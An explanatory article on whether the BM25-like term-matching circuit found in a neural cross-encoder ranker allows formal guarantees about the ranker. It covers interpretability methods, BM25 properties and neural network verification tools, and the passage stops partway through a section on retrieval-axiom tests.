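# Whether classical algorithms found inside neural networks make the networks easier to verify

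## What is a known algorithm inside a neural network, and what counts as verifying it?

A neural ranker is a neural network that scores documents by their relevance to a search query. It learns its scoring rule from large numbers of queries paired with documents, rather than having engineers write it, and the rule is stored in millions of numerical weights. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, analyzed the internals of one commonly used ranker and concluded that it had learned to compute a variant of BM25, a formula that search engines used long before they adopted neural networks.

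Findings like this come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. People understand BM25 well and can prove things about it with school algebra, so they might hope to carry those proofs over to the network. Whether they can depends on what it means for a network to contain a formula and what a proof about a network has to cover.

### What a ranker does with a query and a document

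Lu and colleagues studied a cross-encoder, a network that takes in a query and a document together and outputs one score. Like the large language models behind chatbots, it is a transformer. Its input is a single sequence made up of an opening marker, the query, a separator, the document and a final separator. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix, a table with one row for each of 30,522 possible tokens, then turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a network can link "Toronto" and "Quebec" even though they are spelled differently.

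A stack of layers then revises the numbers at every position in the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a vector called the query, which is unrelated to the search query, for the position it is updating, and a key and a value for every position in the text. The more closely a position's key fits the query vector, the more weight that position gets. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), the head's output is the sum of pᵢ · vᵢ over all positions i, where vᵢ is the value at position i and pᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to one. A head that puts heavy weight on document tokens resembling a given token in the search query has located the matches, and the sum of those weights can serve as a rough count of them.

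The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix of weights, applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU, max(0, x), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. After the last layer, a small classifier converts the numbers at the opening marker into the relevance score. Information in the document can therefore affect the score only by reaching that position.

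Researchers find out which parts of a network matter by interfering with them. For example, a ranker might score two documents from the data of Lu and colleagues for a query about Quebec. The first is "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and the second adds another "Quebec" at the end. In this example, the first gets an invented score of 2.0 and the second 5.0. Patching means running the network on the shorter document while replacing one head's output with the output recorded from the longer one. If the score rises to 3.5, that head carried about half of the effect of the extra word. Ablation means running the longer document and replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs, so that the head no longer carries information specific to this document. If the score drops from 5.0 to 2.5, later parts of the network depended on that information. When a subset of parts passes enough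 of these tests for one task, researchers call it a circuit.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 gives a document d the following score for a query q, summing over the words t of the query:

score(q, d) = Σ (k1 + 1) · IDF(t) · TF(t, d) / (TF(t, d) + K)

The term K depends on the length of the document:

K = k1 · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl)

TF(t, d), the term frequency, is how often the word occurs in the document. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is a weight that is higher the fewer documents contain the word. One simple version is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in a hundred of them gets a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in half of them gets 0.69. The length of the document is |d|, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The engineer sets k1, which controls how quickly repeating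 a word stops raising the score, and b, which controls how much a long document's score is lowered for its length.

With the common settings k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one query word contributes its IDF times the following factor:

| Occurrences of the word | Document of average length | Document twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

For a document of average length, the fraction reduces to 2.2 · TF / (TF + 1.2), which never reaches 2.2 however often the word appears. A page that repeats a search term a thousand times therefore gains little over a page that uses it ten times. The formula ignores word order and synonyms. The variant that Lu and colleagues describe uses a "soft" term frequency that also counts words of similar meaning.

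### Four claims that are easy to run together

The statement that a network "computes BM25" could mean any of these, in rising order of strength:

- Presence: a signal from the formula, such as word rarity, exists somewhere in the network's weights or internal values.
- Use: the network's output depends on that signal.
- Formula: the network combines its signals in the way the known formula does.
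- Completeness: nothing else affects the output.

Lu and colleagues support each of the first three claims with a different kind of evidence. IDF correlates with the leading component of the embedding matrix, which supports presence. Editing that component changes the ranker's scores, which supports use. A linear formula built from the extracted signals correlates with the ranker's scores at about 0.82, which supports the formula claim. They do not claim completeness, and they say that what the formula misses may be due to non-linear effects, parts of the network they did not study, and world knowledge, among other things.

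A guarantee about the network's output needs completeness, or at least a bound on how far the formula falls short of it. The residual error is the difference between the network's score f(x) on an input x and the formula's score g(x). If someone proves that this difference is never larger than ε on any input in some set, then whenever the formula scores document A above document B in that set by more than 2ε, the network must also score A above B, because each score can be off by at most ε. A high correlation between the two scores doesn't support this inference, because it describes typical agreement over a sample and is compatible with a large error on any particular pair of documents.

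Even a small ε may be too large for the purpose. In a document of average length, replacing a filler word with an eleventh occurrence of a query word raises the BM25 factor from 1.964 to 1.984. To conclude from BM25 that the network also raises its score, one would need a bound on the residual error of less than a hundredth of the word's IDF. (This assumes that network and formula score on the same scale.)

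A guarantee does not strictly require presence or use, because a verifier could in principle bound the gap between f and g without anyone knowing what each head does. The interpretability work helps by supplying a good candidate for g.

### Specifications and domains

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the verification problem as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))". The specification consists of the domain X, which is the set of inputs under consideration, and ψ, the property that the network's output f(x) should have. Verification means proving the statement for the whole domain or, in a weaker form, for a share of it. A single input that violates the property, called a counterexample, refutes the statement.

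Writing ψ down is often the hard part for the tasks people give to neural networks. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier. A correct one labels dogs as dogs, but nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Relevance to a query is hard to define for the same reason. People can still write down partial requirements, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label, that a loan decision should not change with the applicant's gender, or that a small network should give the same answers as the large one it replaces.

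BM25 violates an appealing partial requirement for a ranker, that adding a query word to a document never lowers its score. Suppose a query has two words, one rare (IDF 9.2) and one common (IDF 0.69), and a document of average length, 100 words, contains the rare word once and the common word ten times. Adding another occurrence of the common word raises that word's contribution to the score by about 0.012, but it also makes the document longer, which lowers the rare word's contribution by about 0.037, so the total score falls. The requirement does hold (for positive IDF) if the added query word replaces a filler word, so that the length stays fixed. The two versions sound nearly alike in English, but an auditor who proved one and reported the other would be wrong.

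### What tests, interventions and proofs each establish

Two very small networks in Bollig's lecture notes show the differences. Both take two numbers, pass them through three ReLU units and output one number. In the first network, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the output equals max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2. This is always the larger of the two inputs, which can be proved by checking two cases, x1 > x2 and x1 ≤ x2. The second network has the same layout but uses weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It appears to compute the maximum with a small error, since it outputs 3.049 when given 3 and 2, and 9.026 when given 4 and 9.

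Suppose the specification requires the second network's output to lie within 0.1 of the larger input, for any two inputs between 0 and 10. The obvious first step is to test the network on random inputs. If it fails on a share p of inputs, n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Three thousand tests without a failure bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, which still allows ten thousand failures a day in a search service with ten million daily queries. The bound also applies only to inputs that arrive in the way the test inputs did, so it may not hold for pages written to climb the search rankings.

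The second network violates the specification on about 4 per cent of its domain, a thin strip where the first input is much larger than the second. Given 10 and 0, for example, it outputs 10.85. Thirty random tests would all miss the strip nearly a third of the time.

A causal intervention shows what a part of a network does on the inputs the researcher ran. Extending the result to other inputs takes the same statistical step as ordinary testing. For example, given 9 and 4, the second network outputs 9.01. If we switch off its third unit, which responds to x1 − x2, the output drops to 4.02. The unit was contributing the difference between the inputs, as the expression max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2 predicts. This is evidence for the formula claim, which is roughly right. But the network still fails at 10 and 0, because the second unit switches off there and no longer cancels a stray contribution from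 the first.

A proof has to cover the strip. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off, and for any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is a linear function. On this domain the first unit is always on, which leaves at most four cases. A linear function on a region with straight edges takes its extreme values at the corners, so checking the corners of each case shows that the largest error in the domain is 0.85, at inputs 10 and 0. The specification fails, but a weaker one with a tolerance of 0.86 holds for every pair of inputs between 0 and 10. The proof does not apply outside that domain. For example, given −5 and −5, the network outputs 0.07.

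A short program is easier to check than a network mainly because it has fewer cases. BM25 has hardly any branches. At a fixed document length, K in its formula is constant, so TF / (TF + K), which equals 1 − K / (TF + K), can only grow as TF grows. This proves that further occurrences of a word never lower a document's score, for every document and every word with positive IDF. There is also no residual error to bound, because the program is the whole object being checked. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and its weights don't show which of them matter. Researchers on compact proofs (proofs of a network's performance that take less computation than trying every input) have tried to measure whether recognising the program shortens the argument about the network.

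### How far general verifiers reach

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. They tested their solver on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 ReLUs, so naive enumeration would require checking about 10⁹⁰ cases. The solver still proved several properties, such as that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, because most ReLUs never needed splitting into cases. The NP-completeness result concerns worst-case networks, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people train in practice.

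Current tools mostly avoid enumeration by computing bounds. They start from the range of each input and pass the ranges through the network layer by layer, overestimating where necessary, so that any property that holds for the bounds also holds for the network. The resulting bounds can be too loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is 2 · x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the two intermediate results as independent gives −4 to 4. Better methods track such dependencies and, if the bounds are still too loose, split the problem into smaller regions and try again. Memory also limits these tools, because the standard implementations need all their matrices on a single graphics processor.

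Researchers compare neural network verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two people built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

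That is about 94 per cent for the winner, on problems that the proposers selected with time limits in mind. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it is an image classifier, and its specifications cover only changes to the pixels of one picture at a time. The two transformers in the vision-transformer benchmark have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because the proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. The language benchmark checks only a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes in sentence embeddings of 30 numbers, not the language model that produces the embeddings. Even for mid-sized image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The tools can also be wrong. The organisers rejected 94 answers from one of the stronger entrants as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample,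 and they hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Bollig remarks that researchers have so far addressed transformers only sparingly, though work is picking up. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tightened the bounds and verified many robustness problems that earlier methods could not, with a greater advantage on deeper networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts a larger model, GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from OpenAI, and reports checks on its next-word predictions within very small neighbourhoods of an input. The certificates depend on a safety multiplier. At a multiplier of 2.0, the researchers found no false certificate in 450 checks from 150 distinct samples, and the headline success rate at one radius fell from 54 to 40 per cent. By the 3/n rule,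 150 clean samples bound the rate of false certificates at about 2 per cent, provided the samples were not used to choose the multiplier. The certificates are therefore better described as well-tested estimates than as proofs.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to computing the ε that a transferred guarantee would need. It replaces parts of GPT-2 with stand-ins that are easier to interpret, then uses a verifier to search for the smallest provable bound on the difference. Each bound applies within a box just large enough to hold the internal values from several paraphrases of one sentence. The median time is about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer, and the stand-ins are far less faithful for deep layers than for shallow ones. Each bound covers only one layer around one sentence, whereas a guarantee for a ranker would have to cover the whole network and every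 document it might receive.

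## Does a neural ranker really compute BM25?

Researchers had signs that neural rankers behave somewhat like BM25 years before anyone traced a circuit in one. In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) used a cross-encoder built on BERT, an early transformer from Google, to reorder BM25's top 1,000 passages for each query. Passages near the top of BM25's list rarely fell to the bottom of the new one, which suggests that the cross-encoder relies on word matching to some degree. But it ranked passages much better than BM25, scoring 69.33 out of 100 to BM25's 49.59 on NDCG@10, a measure of how well the first ten results put the most relevant passages first. Only a third of its top ten passages came from BM25's top ten, and a quarter came from below rank 100 in BM25's list.

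Rau and Kamps then hid parts of the passages. When they masked every word except the query words, the cross-encoder's score fell to 31.70. This change would not affect BM25, because the query word counts and the passage length stay the same. When they masked only the query words, the cross-encoder still scored 49.89, about what BM25 scores on the full text. The network was not trained to rank heavily masked text, so both scores may understate its ability. Even so, they make it unlikely that the network only counts exact matches. A claim that it computes BM25 must therefore be about a variant that also counts related words. That claim is harder to refute, because a broad enough definition of "related" can cover much of what the network has learned about language.

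### Tracing the circuit

Lu and colleagues studied a smaller cross-encoder, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2. It has 12 layers and learned to rank from MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search queries and passages with human relevance labels. They began from retrieval axioms, which are rules that a good ranking function should obey, such as that more occurrences of a query word should raise a document's score. For each axiom they built pairs or series of documents that differ in one respect:

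| Part of BM25 | Change to the document |
|---|---|
| Term frequency | Append one of the query words |
| Soft term frequency | Append a related word, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec" |
| Levelling off with repetition | Replace pronouns with the query word, one sentence at a time |
| Document length | Append irrelevant sentences, one at a time |

The 10,000 query-document pairs used in these tests came from *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024). Chen's team kept the 100 queries for which an added query word changed another retriever's scores the most. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for their circuit on queries where word matching probably matters more than usual.

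To find the parts that carry each change, Lu and colleagues used path patching. Ordinary patching lets a copied value affect everything after it. In path patching, the researcher copies the output of one part (the sender) from the run on the changed document into the run on the original, recalculates one later part (the receiver), and holds everything else at its original value. If the score changes, the sender affects the score through that receiver. Lu and colleagues started with the final score as the receiver and found the heads that feed it directly. They then made those heads the receivers and worked backwards to the embeddings.

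The circuit starts with 13 matching heads in layers 0 to 8, where a query word attends mostly to its own occurrences in the document and partly to related words. In these heads, the attention weight between two words correlates with the similarity of their embeddings at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.13 in other heads. The sum of a query word's attention over the whole document is its "matching score", which serves as a soft term frequency.

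Two query contextualization heads, in layers 8 and 9, then spread match information from the rarest query words to the rest of the query. BM25 has no such step, because it scores each word separately and adds the scores. Four scoring heads in layer 10 then carry the information from the query words to the opening marker, where the classifier computes the score. One of these heads focuses on the rarest query words, one on the most common, and two on words of medium to high rarity. The same heads carry the signal for exact and related words, and the two sets of patching effects have a correlation of 0.99. An exact match changes the score more than a related word does.

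As a check, Lu and colleagues ablated all 13 matching heads. The average score fell from 5.146 to −4.394 on documents with an added query word, and from −1.998 to −4.611 on documents with an added related word. This left the two kinds of document with nearly equal scores, as one would expect if these heads carry most of the information about matches. However, the 13 heads span nine of the 12 layers, and removing them all could damage almost anything the network does. Lu and colleagues don't report the effect of ablating 13 other heads.

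They also looked for the finer points of BM25 in the matching heads. As a query word recurs, the attention on it rises sharply at first and then levels off, as BM25's term-frequency factor does. This is weaker evidence for BM25 than it seems, because attention weights add up to one. Suppose a head gives each of n occurrences of a word a raw weight a, and everything else in the text a total of R. The word's share of the attention is then

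n · a / (n · a + R) = n / (n + R/a)

This has the same form as TF / (TF + K) in BM25, with K = R/a. R tends to grow with the length of the text. The output of any attention head that matches words in this simple way will level off as TF increases, like BM25, whatever the rest of the network does with that output.

The evidence on document length is inconsistent. By the same arithmetic, irrelevant sentences should draw attention away from the matches. Lu and colleagues report this drop in attention in their main text, but in the appendix they describe attention rising with document length while the relevance score falls, and suggest that later parts of the network separate the mixed signals. The score does fall with length, as it does in BM25, but the paper doesn't establish that the matching heads are responsible.

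### Word rarity in the embedding matrix

BM25 multiplies each word's count by its IDF, so the circuit needs a source for word rarity. Lu and colleagues found one in the embedding matrix using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components ordered by size. The largest component assigns each token one number, and these numbers have a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO. Lower numbers therefore tend to mean rarer words, though the sign is arbitrary. The numbers account for about half of the variation in IDF (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

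To test whether the ranker uses these numbers, the researchers took queries such as "computer science department number" and wrote two documents for each. One repeated the first query word ("computer computer computer") and the other repeated the second ("science science science"). They then scaled the first word's number by up to 40 times to make the word look rarer. The score of the document repeating that word rose, and by more than the other document's score. Making the word look more common had the opposite effect, with small irregularities. In the scoring head that favours rare words, attention from the opening marker to the edited word followed the same pattern.

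This is good causal evidence that the ranker uses the signal, and Lu and colleagues also use the same edit to demote documents with offensive words. It supports the BM25 formula less directly. In BM25, changing the IDF of "computer" would not change the score of "science science science", because that document doesn't contain "computer". The matching scores barely correlate with the rarity numbers (0.14), which is a better sign that the network keeps rarity and matching separate, as the formula does.

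A search engine also computes BM25's IDF from the collection it is searching, whereas the neural ranker's IDF is fixed after training. The ranker's IDF covers only the tokens in its vocabulary, so an unfamiliar name is split into several tokens and has no value of its own. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) compared rankers on 1,656 biology queries and found that a MiniLM-L12 reranker made BM25's results worse. For a query about where in the cell a protein called DymA is found, BM25 ranked the right article second, and the reranker dropped it to 60th. A plausible cause is that the reranker had no IDF value for "DymA" as a whole, though the benchmark did not test this.

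### How well the formula reproduces the scores

Lu and colleagues tested the whole account by trying to rebuild the ranker's scores from the circuit's signals. They fitted a linear regression to the scores, using each query word's matching score, its rarity number and the product of the two. On the held-out fifth of the data, the regression's predictions correlated with the ranker's scores at 0.8157. BM25, with its two constants tuned, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

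Squaring these figures shows that the regression explains about 67 per cent of the variance and BM25 about 18 per cent. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the regression would order about one in five random pairs of documents differently from the ranker, and BM25 would do so for more than one in three.

The comparison favours the regression because its weights are fitted to the same scores it has to predict. The regression also needs more weights for longer queries, which is why the main test used only five-token queries, while BM25 has two constants for queries of any length. The only control, in a follow-up test, replaced the inputs with random ones and produced a correlation close to zero. A harder control would use the attention of 13 heads outside the circuit, since many heads may carry some information about relevance.

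A more serious limitation for proofs is that the regression takes its inputs from the ranker's own attention, so using it requires running the network's first nine layers, including their MLPs. Most of the computation goes into producing those inputs, and the regression describes only how the last steps combine them. BM25 is easy to reason about because its inputs are word counts. A proof about word counts doesn't carry over to attention sums, which depend on the whole text in ways nobody has written down.

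In the follow-up test, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 12 datasets from *BEIR* (2021), a collection of retrieval benchmarks, with queries of 1 to 22 tokens. The rankers had to order the ten documents that BM25 placed highest for each query. The mean results were:

| Scoring method | Correlation with the ranker's scores | Rank correlation with the ranker | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker itself | – | – | 0.510 |
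| Regression on circuit signals | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.527 |
| Regression on random inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.350 |

The correlation with the ranker's scores holds on varied data, which reduces the concern about the specially selected queries. But Lu and colleagues fitted new weights for every query length on these same datasets, so the result shows that the form of the regression generalises, but not that any one set of weights does. The regression also agrees with the ranker less on the order of results than on scores. They note that the regression achieves 88.4 per cent of the ranker's NDCG@10, but random inputs already achieve 69 per cent, so the regression closes about 63 per cent of the gap between random inputs and the ranker. BM25 ranks these documents slightly better than the ranker does, although it agrees with the ranker much less than the regression does.

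The authors acknowledge that the ranker might implement another term-matching formula, such as TF-IDF or query likelihood. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count by its rarity, without levelling off as the count grows. Query likelihood scores a document by the probability of drawing the query's words from it. Both formulas also reward matches and typically give rare words more influence, so most of the tests above would not distinguish them from BM25. The search for the circuit also did not cover the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of each layer's weights in a standard transformer.

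The phrase "computes BM25" can make four different claims. The claims of presence and use have good support in this one network. The formula claim is only loosely true, because the network combines something like a soft match count with something like rarity, and the product of the two helps to predict the score. It would be fair to call this "a BM25-like term-matching circuit". The completeness claim fails because a third of the variance in the main test remains unexplained.

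### Term-frequency heads in another retriever

The earlier study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a second case. It studied TAS-B, a six-layer retriever that turns the query and the document into separate vectors and scores them by their dot product. A head that processes the document therefore has no access to the query's words and can at most detect that a word recurs. Chen and colleagues appended a query word to each document, used a filler word in the comparison document to keep the lengths equal, and patched the heads one at a time. Heads 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out. Patching all four together restored more than the full effect of the added word.

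These heads mattered for the highest-ranked tenth of documents and had almost no effect on the lowest-ranked tenth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. BM25, by contrast, credits an extra occurrence of a query word regardless of what else makes the document relevant.

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the experiment and found that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place. With the error fixed, heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 stood out again and 3.8 did not. When they put the added word at the start of the document instead of the end, the same three heads had a negative effect. The replication also explains why Chen and colleagues had found no important heads in a companion test that deletes query words: only about a tenth of the documents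 contained the word to delete, so most of the pairs were identical.

Chen and colleagues' most telling result is that, in about 8 per cent of equal-length document pairs, the ranker gave a lower score to the document with one more occurrence of the query word. The share rose to about 39 per cent by the tenth addition of the word. With BM25, it would be zero for any word with positive IDF. The documents were unnatural, with one word repeated at the end, so the rate in ordinary text may be lower. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues had selected the queries for their strong response to added words.

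Van Marken and Petcu dropped the problematic pairs before they studied how the effect levels off. In the remaining pairs, the influence of certain heads grew roughly like a logarithm over the first five additions. Unlike BM25's factor, a logarithm grows without limit, but five points are too few to tell the two curves apart.

A second replication, *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025), recovered all four heads, but it used the original team's dataset, so it may have had the same misplaced filler. No heads stood out clearly for Spanish or Chinese text. Document length was hard to study because adding one irrelevant word did not reliably lower TAS-B's score, and the researchers had to double the length of the documents to get a consistent drop. They note that the four heads appear only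 when the query word goes at the end of a highly ranked document, which makes the heads a poor basis for claims about documents in general.

### BM25 applied to a retriever's features

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) took retrievers that represent texts as vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features, here 16 out of 32,768. They then treated the features as words and ranked documents by running ordinary BM25 on them. This result is not further confirmation that neural rankers compute BM25, because the researchers ran BM25 themselves on features taken from the retrievers.

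Using BM25 on a retriever's features improved the results for two models and worsened them for a third. Averaged over 15 datasets, NDCG@10 for the retriever Contriever rose from 0.415 with its own scoring method to 0.474 with BM25 on its features, while BM25 on the actual words scored 0.419. For Nomic, a stronger retriever, the score rose from 0.521 to 0.526. The third model, which compares texts token by token, scored 0.547 with its own method and 0.500 with BM25 on its features.

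In all three cases, the researchers supplied BM25. The retrievers compare vectors by simple geometric similarity, and if Contriever had already been computing BM25 on these features, adding it could not have improved the ranking so much. The study does show that the retrievers contain word-like units whose frequencies resemble those of natural language, with a few very common and many rare. About a third of the features respond to a particular word and most of the others to a topic. Retrieval training seems to matter, since the same procedure on a plain BERT model scored only 0.245. These findings are evidence that the retrievers contain features suited to BM25, but not evidence about which formula the retrievers use.

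### Larger language-model rerankers

Many current rerankers are large language models fine-tuned on relevance labels, and nobody appears to have traced a complete BM25-like circuit in one. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal values of such models and found some classical retrieval features strongly represented and others markedly absent. This is evidence that the models represent certain features, but not that they use them to rank documents.

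Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA, a reranker with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They compared it with the language model it was fine-tuned from and restored the original attention weights in selected layers. Keeping the fine-tuned attention weights in only a few of the middle layers (within 10 to 18) preserved over half of the improvement in ranking, provided that the MLPs in every layer kept their fine-tuned weights.

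In roughly the same region, training had increased attention to rarer words and attention from the document to the query. Across blocks of six layers, the change in attention to rarer words had a correlation of 0.92 with the gain in ranking. Attention to identical words generally fell from layer 11 onwards. The model may still have been matching words, because this measure also counts a word's attention to itself and misses synonyms. A narrower measure, attention from document words to identical words in the query, correlated with the ranking gains as strongly as attention to rarer words did.

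These correlations are weak evidence that the ranker computes the BM25 formula, though they resemble its ingredients. "Rare" here means any word less frequent than about the 180th most common, so the measure separates words like "the" from everything else and can't detect a graded weight like IDF. Neighbouring blocks share five of their six layers, so there are few independent observations. The researchers describe their own account as correlational.

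Large rerankers make mistakes that fit a reliance on word overlap. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie et al., 2025) tested six of them on three datasets. On one dataset, DRUID, the models struggled to beat BM25, and the researchers traced errors to texts whose wording differs from the query's.

### Why a ranker would learn term matching

The simplest explanation is that shared words are among the strongest signs of relevance, so any training method that rewards good rankings will favour a network that detects them. The way people collect relevance labels may add to this. *BEIR* reports that many retrieval datasets used a word-matching system to choose which documents annotators would judge, and that evaluations then count unjudged documents as irrelevant. A document that answers a query in different words is more likely to go unjudged. In a dataset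 about COVID-19, only 6.4 per cent of BM25's top-ten results lacked a judgment.

MS MARCO, the dataset used to train the ranker that Lu and colleagues studied, has a related weakness. According to *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022), annotators saw only the top ten passages from a single retrieval system for each query. If that system favoured passages that share words with the query, the labels favour them too. The bias could also push a network away from word matching, because when every candidate contains the query words, the network has to learn some other way to tell good passages from bad ones. That might be one reason why the cross-encoder in Rau and Kamps's test did so well with the query words masked.

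The architecture probably contributes too. Attention compares every word with every other, which makes matches easy to find, and the levelling-off doesn't have to be learned because the attention weights add up to one. In RankLLaMA, the language model already attended to identical words before it was trained to rank, and training mainly changed how much attention went to rarer words and to the query. This is consistent with rankers inheriting word matching from general language training and learning from relevance labels how to weigh the matches. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on labels from many kinds of search system and see whether the matching heads still appear.

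## Does the BM25 account let anyone guarantee how the ranker behaves?

Some properties of BM25 would make good guarantees for a search engine. For example, under BM25 a page can't reach the top of the results just by repeating a common word, and the proof takes a few lines. The ranker that Lu and colleagues traced contains a BM25-like circuit, but nobody has proved that the ranker has any of these properties. It tends to follow some of them, but researchers have found violations of several.

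### What the formula proves

If every query word has a positive IDF, a document containing none of them has a TF of zero for each, so BM25 scores it zero and ranks it below any document that contains one. The cross-encoder's scores can be negative, so zero is not its lowest score. The closest equivalent guarantee would be that it always ranks documents with query words above documents without them. That would defeat much of the purpose of a neural ranker, since people use one partly to find answers worded differently from the query. Rau and Kamps's cross-encoder still ranked passages about as well as BM25 after they masked every query word.

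BM25 also limits how much one query word can add to a document's score. The term-frequency factor levels off below k1 + 1, so a word adds less than (k1 + 1) · IDF. With k1 = 1.2, a word found in half of all documents (IDF 0.69) adds less than 1.52. A word found in one document in ten thousand (IDF 9.2) adds 9.2 if it occurs once in a document of average length. For a query of these two words, a document that contains only the common word, however many times, can never outrank an average-length document that contains the rare one.

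Part of this argument carries over to the network. The attention weights in a head add up to one, so a query word's matching score in any of the 13 matching heads can't exceed one. Each word's contribution to the regression that Lu and colleagues fitted therefore has a maximum, but this is proved only for the regression. In the ranker, the heads pass on vectors, and later layers may amplify small differences between them. The ranker's total score does have an upper limit, because the network rescales its internal vectors at every layer, but that limit is probably far too loose to show how much one word can add.

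BM25 also scores each query word separately. If document length stays fixed, changing the count of one query word doesn't affect what the others contribute, and swapping one non-query word for another has no effect. The cross-encoder's query contextualization heads violate this independence. Lu and colleagues did find further evidence that the ranker handles rarity and matching separately. When they patched the signal from the matching heads into the part of the scoring heads that determines where they attend, the score hardly changed. This suggests that the weight on a query word doesn't depend much on how well the document matches it, at least on the inputs they tested.

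Two more properties concern length. Adding text without query words increases K, so it lowers the score of any document that contains a query word. And pasting a second copy of a document after the first never lowers its score. The second copy doubles both TF and |d|, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by two gives

TF / (TF + k1 · ((1 − b)/2 + b · |d| / avgdl))

This fraction is at least as large as the original, because the only change is from (1 − b) to (1 − b)/2. The proof treats the average document length in the collection as fixed. For a word that occurs once in a document of average length, the factor rises from 1.00 to 1.07.

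### Why a correlation of 0.82 is not enough

The ranker probably doesn't stay close enough to the regression for guarantees about the regression to be useful. The regression leaves about a third of the variance in the ranker's scores unexplained, so the standard deviation of the residual error is about 0.58 times that of the scores.

If the residuals of different documents are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.58 · √2 ≈ 0.82. When the regression puts document A above document B by one standard deviation of the ranker's scores, the ranker would reverse the order if the residuals differed by more than that in B's favour, which would happen about 11 per cent of the time. With a gap of half a standard deviation, it would reverse the order about 27 per cent of the time.

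These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured how the residuals are distributed. The published correlation also pools documents from many queries, whereas a ranking compares documents for one query. If some queries get high scores for all their documents and others get low ones, the pooled correlation partly reflects differences that don't affect any ranking. In the follow-up test on 12 datasets, the rank correlation averaged 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.31, apparently across queries. Some of that spread is noise from short lists, because random inputs gave a standard deviation of 0.38.

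A better fit would still leave the ranker unreliable on near-ties, where people most need an explanation of the ranking. With a correlation of 0.99 and the same assumptions, the ranker would reverse documents one standard deviation apart less than once in a million times, but it would reverse documents a tenth of a standard deviation apart about 31 per cent of the time. The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) reports that attempts to explain neural rankings by combinations of retrieval axioms also failed for pairs of documents with similar scores.

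The normal distribution is also the wrong model for pages that people write to exploit the ranker. Someone who can try many versions of a page will keep the one with the largest residual in its favour.

### Tests against retrieval axioms

Researchers can also test directly whether a ranker satisfies the axioms, without examining its internals. In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, first presented in 2020, Câmara and Hauff (2022) tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they had trained to rank web documents, on nine axioms. For each axiom except the one about duplication, they searched a real collection for documents that the axiom puts in a definite order, then checked whether the model ranked them in that order.

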